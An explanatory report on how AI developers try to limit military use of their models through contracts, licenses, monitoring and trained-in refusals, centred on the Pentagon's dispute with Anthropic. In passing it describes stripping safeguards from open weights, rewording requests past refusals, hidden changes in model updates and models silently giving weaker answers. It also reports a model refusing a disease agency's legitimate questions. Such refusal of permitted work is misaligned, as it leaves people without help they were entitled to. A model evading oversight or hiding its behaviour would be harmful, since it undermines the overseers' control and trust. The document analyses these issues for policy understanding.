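Israel's armed forces develop many of their own intelligence and targeting systems but rely on American companies for much of the storage, computing power and general-purpose AI around those systems. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including the military. Microsoft has a separate relationship with the defense ministry.

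The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The data it kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. These figures come from internal company information and measure total consumption, so they do not show how much of the AI was used for translation or transcription and how much contributed to choosing targets.

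Israel relies on cloud services that the provider can shut off, so it is more vulnerable to a refusal than an army that holds its own copy of a model. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025. Israel had tried to prevent such a cutoff by Google and Amazon. The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in October 2025 that the Nimbus contract forbids the two companies to suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if its use breaks their terms of service. Israeli officials reportedly feared that employees or shareholders would pressure the companies to withdraw. Google has said that Nimbus is not for highly sensitive or classified military work, which may limit what the clause covers in practice.

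### Whether foreign suppliers are freer to refuse

A foreign supplier has more protection from punishment than a domestic one. DJI and Microsoft each withdrew from a military customer, and neither Ukraine nor Israel could do to them what the Pentagon did to Anthropic. A customer government can cancel a foreign company's contracts and put pressure on its local staff, but it has little power over the company's home market, where the company may make most of its money. Chinese suppliers to the PLA have the least protection, because their owners, courts, investors and largest customers are all inside one political system.

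But domestic suppliers have refused too. Google left Project Maven in 2018 and Anthropic held to its restrictions in 2026, both in the United States, where a company can sue the government and sometimes win. Being domestic exposed Anthropic to harsher consequences for refusing, but it could still refuse. Whether a supplier can refuse seems to depend at least as much on its country's courts and its other sources of income as on its nationality.

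Foreign suppliers must also obey their own governments. Ukraine lost its satellite images and India lost Anthropic's models because the US government decided it, regardless of what the companies wanted. This makes foreign suppliers riskier for customers, but it doesn't give the companies more freedom, because they have as little discretion when ordered to withdraw as when ordered to supply.

A developer's ability to restrict military use of its product can depend more on the contract and the form of the product than on its own government or the customer's. Google and Amazon are foreign to Israel, yet the reported terms of the Nimbus contract leave them less room to refuse than Microsoft had. DJI and Meta objected when foreign armies used their products, but with almost no effect, because the armies already had the drones or the model weights or could get them elsewhere. Mistral is French,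 but hosting its models on French servers would limit its control in much the same way if it were American.

European governments are mainly trying to protect themselves from Washington. Replacing Palantir with a company from its own country makes a ministry less likely to lose its software to an American cut-off, but it also makes the supplier subject to the ministry's procurement and requisition powers. That company would probably find it harder than Palantir to refuse a military use it objected to.

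## Kinds of use restriction and what each can enforce

A use restriction is any limit that a model's maker places on how the model is used. How well it works depends on what the maker still controls when a user ignores it. Microsoft could cut off an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025 because the unit was using Microsoft's servers. When Chinese military researchers built a chatbot on Meta's Llama model, Meta could only protest, because the researchers already had the weights.

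A developer can write a use restriction into a contract or license, train it into the model, or impose it by monitoring customers and controlling the service. To enforce the restriction, someone has to detect a breach, prove it if the customer denies it, and have a way to respond.

### Usage policies

In a usage policy, the customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes, but the software does nothing to enforce the promise. Anthropic presents the forbidden purposes partly as a matter of product quality. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes Anthropic as describing them as "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

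The customer is the first to know of a breach and has the least reason to report it. A maker that can't read the prompts has to hear about it from an integrator, a whistleblower or a journalist. Proving a breach is even harder, because the maker would need to show what users asked, what they did with the answers, and that the policy's wording prohibits this. A search through the records of 10,000 people might be mass surveillance or an ordinary investigation, depending on who the people are and why the analyst is looking. In a military case, the government would hold the evidence, much of it probably classified, and could ask a court to exclude it under the state secrets privilege.

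Even if a maker proved a breach, its remedies would be weak. Anthropic's policy bound the Pentagon's prime contractor, so Anthropic's claim would normally be against that contractor, which is also its distributor. Courts usually award money for a broken contract, and damages are hard to calculate when the forbidden use cost the maker nothing.

Stopping work is risky too, because the standard disputes clause obliges a defense contractor to keep working until the dispute is resolved. Trope concludes that if Google had stopped work on Project Maven under a contract with that clause, it would probably have been in material breach itself. Officials also report on each contractor's performance at least once a year, and agencies consult these reports when they award new contracts. Trope suggests that the risk of breach and the performance reports may both have influenced Google's decision to continue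 with Maven despite its employees' protests. A company with an other transaction agreement can negotiate different terms.

Even so, a usage policy has some effect. Military lawyers and contracting officers generally expect the department to keep its contracts, and the Pentagon would hardly have fought so hard to remove terms it meant to ignore. It complained that the terms interfered with operations. According to Under Secretary Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a commander could reasonably object to calling a supplier during an operation. Michael cited this arrangement as the basis for his claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company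 had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

### Licenses on open weights

An open-weight license contains similar promises, but the maker usually doesn't know who has accepted them. Anyone can download the model, pass copies to others and run it on a closed network. ChatBIT, the Chinese chatbot built on Llama, became public because its developers described it in a paper. Otherwise, Meta would probably never have known about it. The maker also has to prove that a suspect system came from its model, which is difficult when the user has trained the model further and won't let outsiders examine it.

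A developer usually responds to a breach by terminating the license and demanding that the user delete the model. This has some force against a company in the developer's own country, which the developer can sue, but almost none against a foreign army. Even a sympathetic court would have to decide whether copyright protects weights produced by training, which is legally unsettled. The developer can release its next model on stricter terms or not at all, but copies already downloaded will keep working. DeepSeek instead relaxed its terms, so the license for its R1 model does not restrict military use.

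Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards the maker trained into them. Those safeguards may still prevent casual misuse, but an army with competent engineers can decide whether to keep them.

### Monitoring and control of the service

A maker that runs the model on its own servers is in a much stronger position to enforce its restrictions. It can check its own records instead of relying on what the customer reports, and it can block a request or close an account without going to court. The commercial version of Claude, for example, has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful while it is happening, and in some cases they intervene.

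In its February 2026 statement, Anthropic said that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it had shut down party-sponsored cyberattacks that attempted to abuse Claude. The company was defending its patriotism at the time, and outsiders can't check the figure. Still, it could act against these users on its own authority, which it could not do with a copy of Claude on a Pentagon network.

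Monitoring lets the maker see what a customer asks, but reveals much less about who the customer really is or what happens to the answer. It did not stop Chinese military researchers from using American models' answers to train their own systems. Customers must also let the maker see their prompts. An army's prompts could reveal what it knows and plans, so it has good reason to refuse, or to insist that only people with security clearances look at them.

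A maker that hosts its model can also switch off the whole service. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after the US government issued an export control directive, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. The government was worried that the models could find software vulnerabilities and that users could get around the safeguards. A few early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept their access to a preview version of Mythos. Because the government can order a shutdown like this one, a company that keeps the power to cut off its customers also gives that power to its own government.

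Developers can exert a slower kind of control by withholding updates and support. Once a developer's contractual obligations end, it can decline to supply the next model or fix problems with the current one, and it doesn't have to prove a breach. But the customer's existing copy keeps working, so the pressure builds only as other companies' models improve. The loss of updates also affects every user, including translators and logistics staff who never broke the rules.

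### Refusals trained into the model

A refusal trained into the model takes effect before the user receives an answer, so nobody has to detect or prove a breach. It also works without a connection to the developer, because it is part of the model's weights. An official who thinks a contract term is wrong can ignore it and argue about it afterward, but can't do the same when the model refuses. In this sense, a trained-in refusal binds more firmly than a contract. Users can sometimes get around a refusal by rewording the request, but not reliably.

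The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into such refusals in 2025, when its staff were using the commercial version of Claude, and needed help from Anthropic and its partners. A disease agency presumably has many legitimate questions about dangerous pathogens that a model built for the public may refuse to answer. Anthropic called the issue "almost resolved" in an email exchange with the Pentagon that began in December, so the fix evidently took some time.

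Judge Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. The government nevertheless cited the episode repeatedly in its briefs.

An episode like this would matter more to a military than it did to the CDC. A commander's lawyers can read a contract before an operation and plan around it, but nobody can list in advance every prompt that a model will refuse. A refusal may result from an unlucky choice of words, and a unit under fire cannot wait for the developer to retrain the model. After an open refusal, the user at least knows to try something else. A model could also give a weaker answer without indicating it, and the user might never notice.

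Michael made a version of this argument about Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out the values Anthropic trains into the model. He told CNBC that Claude models "pollute" the supply chain because they have a "different policy preference" built in, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He said this could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons or body armor. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that he had earlier portrayed the constitution as a corporate plot. His concern about hidden preferences is legitimate for any model, since every developer trains some preferences into its product. But the constitution is evidence of what Anthropic intends, not of poor performance on military work. Anthropic said in sworn evidence that its government customers had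 only ever praised Claude's performance.

The Pentagon also appears to have minded refusals less than contract terms. *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain* quotes a statement, apparently from OpenAI's side of the negotiations, that described the department's position as "refuse whatever requests you want", so long as the company did not use its policies to govern operational decisions. A commenter in the same discussion found this confusing, because a model that refuses seems more of a nuisance than a contract clause.

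The Pentagon's position makes more sense if its main concern was who has authority over its decisions. It can test a model, find some of its refusals and decide for itself whether to choose another product, whereas signing a usage policy gives a company a say in what it may do. But this explanation does not fit well with Michael's attack on the constitution, and the department may have had more than one objection.

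Refusals are also of limited value to developers because a model responds to the text in front of it, while many restrictions concern the purpose behind the text. A request to summarize 500 messages looks much the same whether the senders are foreign officers or American citizens. An integrator's software may also divide a large task into pieces, none of which looks suspicious. Both of Anthropic's red lines have this problem, because the first depends on whom the government is watching and the second on whether a person approves an attack after the model has given its answer. Training a model to refuse works better against requests that are objectionable on their face, such as a request for instructions for making a nerve agent.

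### How control weakens as the model moves

The developer loses its ability to monitor and intervene as the model moves further from the developer's servers. The table shows the usual arrangement, though a contract can change it.

| Where the model runs | What the maker can see | What the maker can stop | What still restricts the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's own servers | Prompts and answers, within its privacy terms | A request, an account or the whole service | Usage policy, monitoring and refusals |
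| A partner's cloud | Often only what the partner shares | New versions, and existing access if its contract with the partner allows | Usage policy, the partner's controls and refusals |
| A classified network, using a delivered copy | Only what the customer shares | New versions and support | Usage policy and refusals |
| The user's own machines, after an open download | Nothing | Nothing | License, and refusals until the user removes them |

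The biggest change often comes at the second step, before any secrecy is involved. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, a model's maker usually can't see customers' prompts. The partner could detect misuse and act on it, but it has its own relationship with the customer and may interpret the rules differently. On a classified network, security rules also prevent the partner from telling the maker much about what it sees.

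### Claude Gov as a test case

An analyst might use Claude Gov to compile profiles of thousands of Americans, which Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon forbids. The model might refuse if the prompts made the purpose obvious. But Anthropic had adapted its models for this kind of customer. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, said in a sworn declaration that it had fine-tuned (trained further) a Claude Sonnet model to match the classified environment.

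If the model answered, its monitor would only record a risk score, which Anthropic could not read. Whoever has access to the records on the government's side would therefore have the first chance to notice the breach. The integrator might also notice, but it would have to report its largest customer to one of its suppliers.

If Anthropic learned of the profiles anyway, perhaps from a newspaper, it could not inspect the prompts to confirm the story, and the Pentagon could decline to discuss classified work. Anthropic also could not alter or shut down the copy in use. It could complain to the prime contractor, ask the Pentagon to investigate, or refuse to provide the next model. This is what Judge Lin meant by "a purely contractual limit".

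Something similar happened in early 2026, but without a breach. An Anthropic executive, whom the government did not name, commented to a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael took the comment as questioning whether the use was proper. He also wrote that the existing terms clearly permitted it, and Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael didn't identify anything the company had done to stop the use.

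The department nevertheless gave the comment as one of its reasons for distrusting Anthropic. This is a problem for any developer without access to prompts, because asking questions is one of the few ways it can find out how a customer is using its model, and the customer may treat the questions as interference. The government replies that a supplier's doubts during active operations are a warning that it might not support the next operation.

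The government's account of the technical danger changed during the case. In his March 2 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. He repeated the warning in a March 17 declaration, calling such interference "reasonably likely". His March 24 declaration discussed only the risk from new versions. In May, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) still summarized the Pentagon's position as a fear that the company might "pull the plug at any time". But in the California case, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and they did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access.

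The remaining concern was that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a new model. This is a serious possibility in principle, because a developer that has lost control over deployed copies still trains the next model, nobody can fully explain how a large model produces its answers, and testers can try only a limited number of prompts. But Judge Lin noted that many IT suppliers could hide something in an update. The Pentagon tests every new Claude model and decides when to install it, and the government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate.

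### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI says it kept more technical control when it reached its own agreement for classified work on February 27, 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. In it, OpenAI criticized other AI developers for reducing their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies for national security work. That criticism was largely accurate for Claude Gov.

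OpenAI described several safeguards for the agreement:

- The Pentagon reaches the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI does not install them on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone.
- OpenAI runs its own "safety stack", the set of protective systems around the model. This includes classifiers, smaller programs that check for forbidden uses, and OpenAI can update them.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.
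- OpenAI can end the contract if the government violates it.

On paper, this fills most of the gaps in Claude Gov. The classifiers can detect a breach, the cleared staff can investigate it, and the company can respond without first taking back a copy of the model. OpenAI also said on March 2 that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. A limit on which agencies may log in is much easier to enforce than a limit on what they use the service for.

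In an internal memo on February 27, Amodei called the safety layer that OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater". The news site The Information later published the memo, and Judge Lin quotes it. Amodei was a competitor who had lost the Pentagon's business only hours earlier, and OpenAI had not yet published its account. But the design OpenAI later published does leave room for doubt about whether the safety layer would work.

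The weakest part of OpenAI's argument is its claim that a cloud service could not power fully autonomous weapons because they would require a model on the device itself. That may be true of a drone that has to operate while an enemy is jamming its radio link. But a model in a data center could choose targets and send them to weapons that remain connected, and only the classifiers, the contract and the staff could prevent this.

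Classifiers have the same difficulty with purpose as refusals do, because they examine text and not what happens afterward. OpenAI's statement that they would let it "independently verify" that nobody had crossed its red lines is therefore a strong claim. The cleared staff can ask more questions, but secrecy rules would probably keep them from telling the public, or most of their colleagues, what they learned. The contract language OpenAI published covers permitted uses, which it ties closely to existing law, but omits the terms that give the company control of its safety stack. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Pentagon may insist on a change, or whether a classifier can stop a request or only report it. OpenAI also wrote its post before there was any experience of using the system, so the post describes how it should work.

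Ending the contract is a drastic remedy for a single breach because every user would lose the model at once. OpenAI said it did not expect to need this remedy. If it did end the contract during a conflict, the military would suffer the kind of interruption Michael had warned that Anthropic might cause.

By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon let OpenAI keep more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The government could defend the difference on the grounds that OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and so had less reason to interfere with a lawful operation. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a supplier, but it depends on the Pentagon trusting how OpenAI will use its control, and a new dispute over what counts as lawful could quickly weaken that trust.

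## Pledges dropped, work refused and service withdrawn

Companies have limited military use of their AI by making pledges, refusing contracts and withdrawing services. A pledge is a public promise not to support a particular use. A refusal means turning down a contract or letting it lapse, and a withdrawal means cutting off a customer that already relies on the service. A pledge costs the company nothing until someone offers to pay for the work it rules out, while a withdrawal loses revenue immediately and may leave soldiers without a tool they were using.

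### Four policies, before and after

Four leading developers (OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic) published limits on military use and later loosened them. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported OpenAI's change. The wording for the other three comes from their own documents: Google's 2018 principles and their replacement in its *Responsible AI*, the policy Meta attached to its Llama models, and a June 2024 announcement by Anthropic.

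| Company and date of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No harming people, for example by using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | One usage policy for all customers | Selected agencies may use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" |
| Meta, November 2024 | No "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same ban, but US security agencies and their contractors have permission |
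| Google, February 2025 | No technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Work will "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

Google's 2018 pledge was narrower than people tend to remember. On the same page, the company said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" also left room for a general product that also helped with targeting. Still, the pledge was a list that anyone could check a contract against, and the 2025 text has no such list. NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new text's reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

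When Google removed the ban, it explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that democracies should lead its development amid global competition. A company that sells one model to everybody can't easily say what the model's principal purpose is, but it could solve that problem by rewriting the ban to cover uses instead of products. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

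OpenAI had a better practical case for narrowing its ban on "military" uses. It was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and a spokesperson told Army Technology that it was unclear whether the old ban allowed such work. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, objected that the new policy emphasized legality over safety, since developing weapons is often lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, pointed out that a ban on weapons alone would leave OpenAI free to support the command systems that direct them.

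OpenAI's old ban on military use had done little. The company had declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found signs that military staff were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

Meta exempted some users from Llama's ban on military use and kept the ban for everyone else. It announced the change within days of news that Chinese military researchers had built a chatbot on Llama. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) listed partners that included Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta soon extended the permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Mobile World Live. The 2025 license for Llama 4, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB,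 still contains the military ban. Permission therefore depends on the user's country, and the rule has least effect on the countries it excludes, because they can download the weights too.

Anthropic loosened its terms in several steps. The 2024 exception covered intelligence analysis, such as warning of possible military action, and kept the bans on designing weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Axios' *Anthropic plans national security expansion* (2025) reported four further changes that the company was planning:

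- government customers could conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, with a human involved;
- Claude could make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyze it;
- customers could generate military content, such as war games and training materials;
- customers could explore possible future uses in a closed test environment.

On February 27, 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that it supported every lawful national security use outside its two red lines. Twenty months earlier, it had a list of bans with one exception. Its public *Usage Policy* is much stricter than the statement and still forbids customers to develop software for targeting or fire control. But the policy also allows the company to write different terms for a government if the company judges the safeguards adequate.

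Military use continued or grew after each of these changes, which shows how weak a pledge is. The customer it restricts is glad to see it dropped, and the employees and members of the public who relied on it usually have no right to enforce it. OpenAI rewrote its policy without announcing the change. None of this proves that the companies acted in bad faith, since they wrote their early bans when their models could do little for an army.

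### Google's exit from Project Maven

Google supplied Project Maven with image recognition for drone video. It won the work in September 2017 and tried to conceal its role behind a contractor, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018). The contract became public in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter stating that "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics supported the protest. Executives played the contract down as a $9 million project, but The Intercept reported that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

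On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Days later, Google said its cloud business "honors its contracts" and would work with the Pentagon to meet its obligations. Letting the contract run out fits Trope's suggestion that ending it early would have risked a breach.

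In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, Kraus (2026) explains that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms in Afghanistan after Google's contract ended, with another company maintaining them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and quietly stopped its Maven work, as Wingfield and Gold reported in *Apple Ends AI Startup’s Work on ‘Project Maven’ After Acquisition*. Google also kept an indirect connection to the program. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, said the company taking over would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers.

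Larger companies soon joined in. From 2019 Microsoft received about $30 million for work related to Project Maven, and from 2020 Amazon received about $20 million, according to DatacenterDynamics. The evidence for the connection is indirect. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* reports that the two companies' subcontracts do not mention Maven, although other subcontracts under the same deals do.

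Palantir started working on a platform for displaying Project Maven's results in 2018, while Google was still supplying image recognition. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) therefore oversimplifies by presenting Palantir as Google's replacement. The program revived Palantir's fading business with the Pentagon. Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* reports that officials later certified the company as the only possible source of the platform.

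Other suppliers therefore took over the work, though Kraus calls Google's departure a major setback for the program. In 2021, a US drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. One member of the Maven team argued that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the technology. Nobody can test this claim, and Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. It is still a serious objection to refusing such work, because the technology a company withholds might also have helped soldiers avoid killing the wrong people.

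### What employees have achieved since

Google's staff tried again on April 27, 2026, when more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). In their letter, they argued that Google could not monitor its models on isolated networks, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google signed the agreement anyway and told employees in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

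In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher said that the letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the number in 2018, and that many colleagues did not know about the deal. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that the response was weaker because layoffs had made staff less secure and because, after 2018, Google had closed the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that employees had used to organize.

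Google's situation had also changed. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, so management could argue that refusing would achieve little. The government's response to Anthropic's refusal had shown that refusing could harm a company.

Senior support did not stop the deal either. Alex Turner, a research scientist, spent two months trying to prevent it, partly by lobbying Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and later resigned. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. The docket of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit lists a brief from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity.

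Others left too. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported a director's departure in June, and *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported the resignation of research engineer Sofia Liguori in October. None of these resignations is known to have changed the agreement.

Some DeepMind employees in Britain have turned to union organizing. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on November 12 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body for such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google said it had "acted in good faith from the outset". According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), the union would represent 1,000 to 1,200 people, and its organizers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.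 Winning the vote would not give them that right, because British law requires an employer to bargain with a recognized union only over pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more.

Pressure seems to have had more effect at OpenAI, where customers joined in. After the company signed its own Pentagon agreement in February 2026, some staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned and users boycotted ChatGPT. Nolan writes that chief executive Sam Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The Pentagon's assurance about its intelligence agencies followed within days. The military use went ahead, but with a limit OpenAI had not initially announced.

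### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX controls Starlink much more tightly than Anthropic controls a model on a military network. Every terminal connects through the company's satellites, so SpaceX can choose where the signal works and which terminals may use it. Ukraine's forces began relying on Starlink within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022.

That September, Ukraine wanted to steer explosive sea drones at the Russian fleet in Crimea, where Starlink had no coverage. Officials asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, to switch it on. He refused, and later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk first said that he had shut off existing coverage rather than refused to extend it, an error Isaacson later corrected.

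SpaceX may actually have withdrawn service the same month. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown during a Ukrainian offensive near Kherson and that troops lost contact with their drones. SpaceX disputed the report, but it has acknowledged a later restriction. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones.

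Musk could point out that Starlink was a civilian service whose terms prohibited offensive use, and that he feared nuclear escalation. Ukrainian officials replied that his decision had protected ships that later fired missiles at Ukrainian cities. Whoever was right about the danger, a private executive had decided whether Ukraine's military could carry out a wartime operation.

SpaceX's restrictions disrupted particular operations but did not end Ukraine's military use of Starlink. Ukrainian sea drones attacked Sevastopol in October 2022, and Ukraine kept using Starlink along the front. The Pentagon had left SpaceX to set the limits until 2023, when it began buying service for Ukraine. The New York Times reported that the purchase included several hundred terminals for which the Pentagon would decide where the signal worked.

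In February 2026, SpaceX used its control of Starlink against Russia, whose forces had obtained terminals through middlemen and mounted some on drones. Working with Ukraine's defense ministry, SpaceX blocked terminals in Ukraine that were not on an approved list.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft acted against an Israeli customer only after journalists reported what it was doing. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure servers, largely in the Netherlands. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence that the military had used its products to harm people in Gaza.

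Microsoft brought in outside lawyers for a second review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers had not read the customer's data, but Microsoft's business records, including records of storage in the Netherlands, supported parts of the published report. A hosting company can therefore find some evidence that a customer has broken its terms without reading the customer's data. Employees had been protesting for more than a year, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them, but the report gave the company something specific to check.

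The surveillance probably moved to another supplier. According to The Guardian, the unit transferred the recordings out of the Dutch data center within days of the August report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's contract with Israel reportedly forbids the company to suspend service. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

### Drug makers and executions

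Drug makers have tried for more than 15 years to keep their ordinary commercial products from being used in executions, a lawful government use. In 2010, most US states with the death penalty used sodium thiopental, an anesthetic, as the first drug in lethal injections. Hospira, its only US maker, dropped the drug in January 2011. The company had planned to make it in Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions, which Hospira could not give.

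States switched to another sedative, pentobarbital. Its Danish maker, Lundbeck, responded in July 2011 by replacing open sales to wholesalers with shipments through a single pharmacy to buyers who signed a promise not to pass the drug on for executions. By the time Pfizer imposed its own controls on seven drugs in 2016, more than 20 companies had taken similar steps, and states had no open source of approved drugs for executions.

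States found several ways around the controls:

- Some imported thiopental from a wholesaler that operated out of a London driving school. Federal agents seized Georgia's stock in 2011, and the courts later blocked such imports.
- Others paid compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and passed laws to keep the suppliers' names secret.
- Several changed to other drugs, including midazolam, a sedative that featured in some badly prolonged executions in 2014.
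- A few adopted different methods. Alabama first used nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025.

The companies also sued, with mixed results. In July 2018 a Nevada judge halted an execution after the drug maker Alvogen complained that the state had obtained its midazolam by deception. The next month Nebraska executed a man despite a suit by Fresenius Kabi, which believed the state was using two of its drugs.

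A threat to other customers' supply worked better in Missouri. The state planned to execute a prisoner with propofol, a common surgical anesthetic made mostly in Europe. This put the supply to American hospitals at risk under European Union export rules. The governor called off the execution in October 2013, and the state switched to pentobarbital.

Executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 11 in 2021, though fewer death sentences and the pandemic also contributed. They rose above 40 again in 2025. The drug makers kept most of their own products out of executions and caused years of delay, but the states continued executing people by other means.

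A small pharmacy can mix a few grams of pentobarbital, but armies would find it harder to replace a leading AI model in this way because no small firm can train the equivalent of Claude. However, an army that holds a model's weights can run the same copy indefinitely, whereas a drug maker that loses track of one vial can still control the next shipment.

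## What "any lawful use" permits

In 2026 the Pentagon began asking AI developers for a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's own policy forbids it. Under such a term, the limits on military use come from statutes, treaties and the government's own rules. These leave large gaps around autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, the two subjects of Anthropic's red lines.

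### The January memo

Secretary Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard Pentagon demand in the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a memo issued on January 9. The memo requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to add the phrase to any department contract to buy AI services. The memo does not define "lawful" or specify whether officials must reopen existing contracts.

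The term lets the military use the model but doesn't guarantee that the model will do what it is asked. A developer that accepts the term can't claim a breach of contract when an officer uses the model to plan a strike, but the model may still answer badly or refuse. The memo addresses model behavior separately, by ruling out models with "ideological 'tuning'" and ordering objectivity tests for use in choosing products.

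Defense One (2026) took "any lawful use" to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general. That is a fair reading of the contract term, but it leaves out Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which adds its own requirements and which the memo did not repeal.

The memo may have weakened such policies in another way. It created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those not set by Congress in law. Hegseth wanted obstacles removed in areas including testing and certification. The rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, not a statute, so read literally, the memo could let the board waive parts of them. Hegseth may not have intended this, since the directive has its own waiver procedure, but he did write that "the risks of not moving fast enough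 outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The Pentagon's phrase for its May agreements, "lawful operational use", adds the word "operational", which might limit the permission to military operations or might change nothing. Only the unpublished contracts could show which.

### NSPM-11

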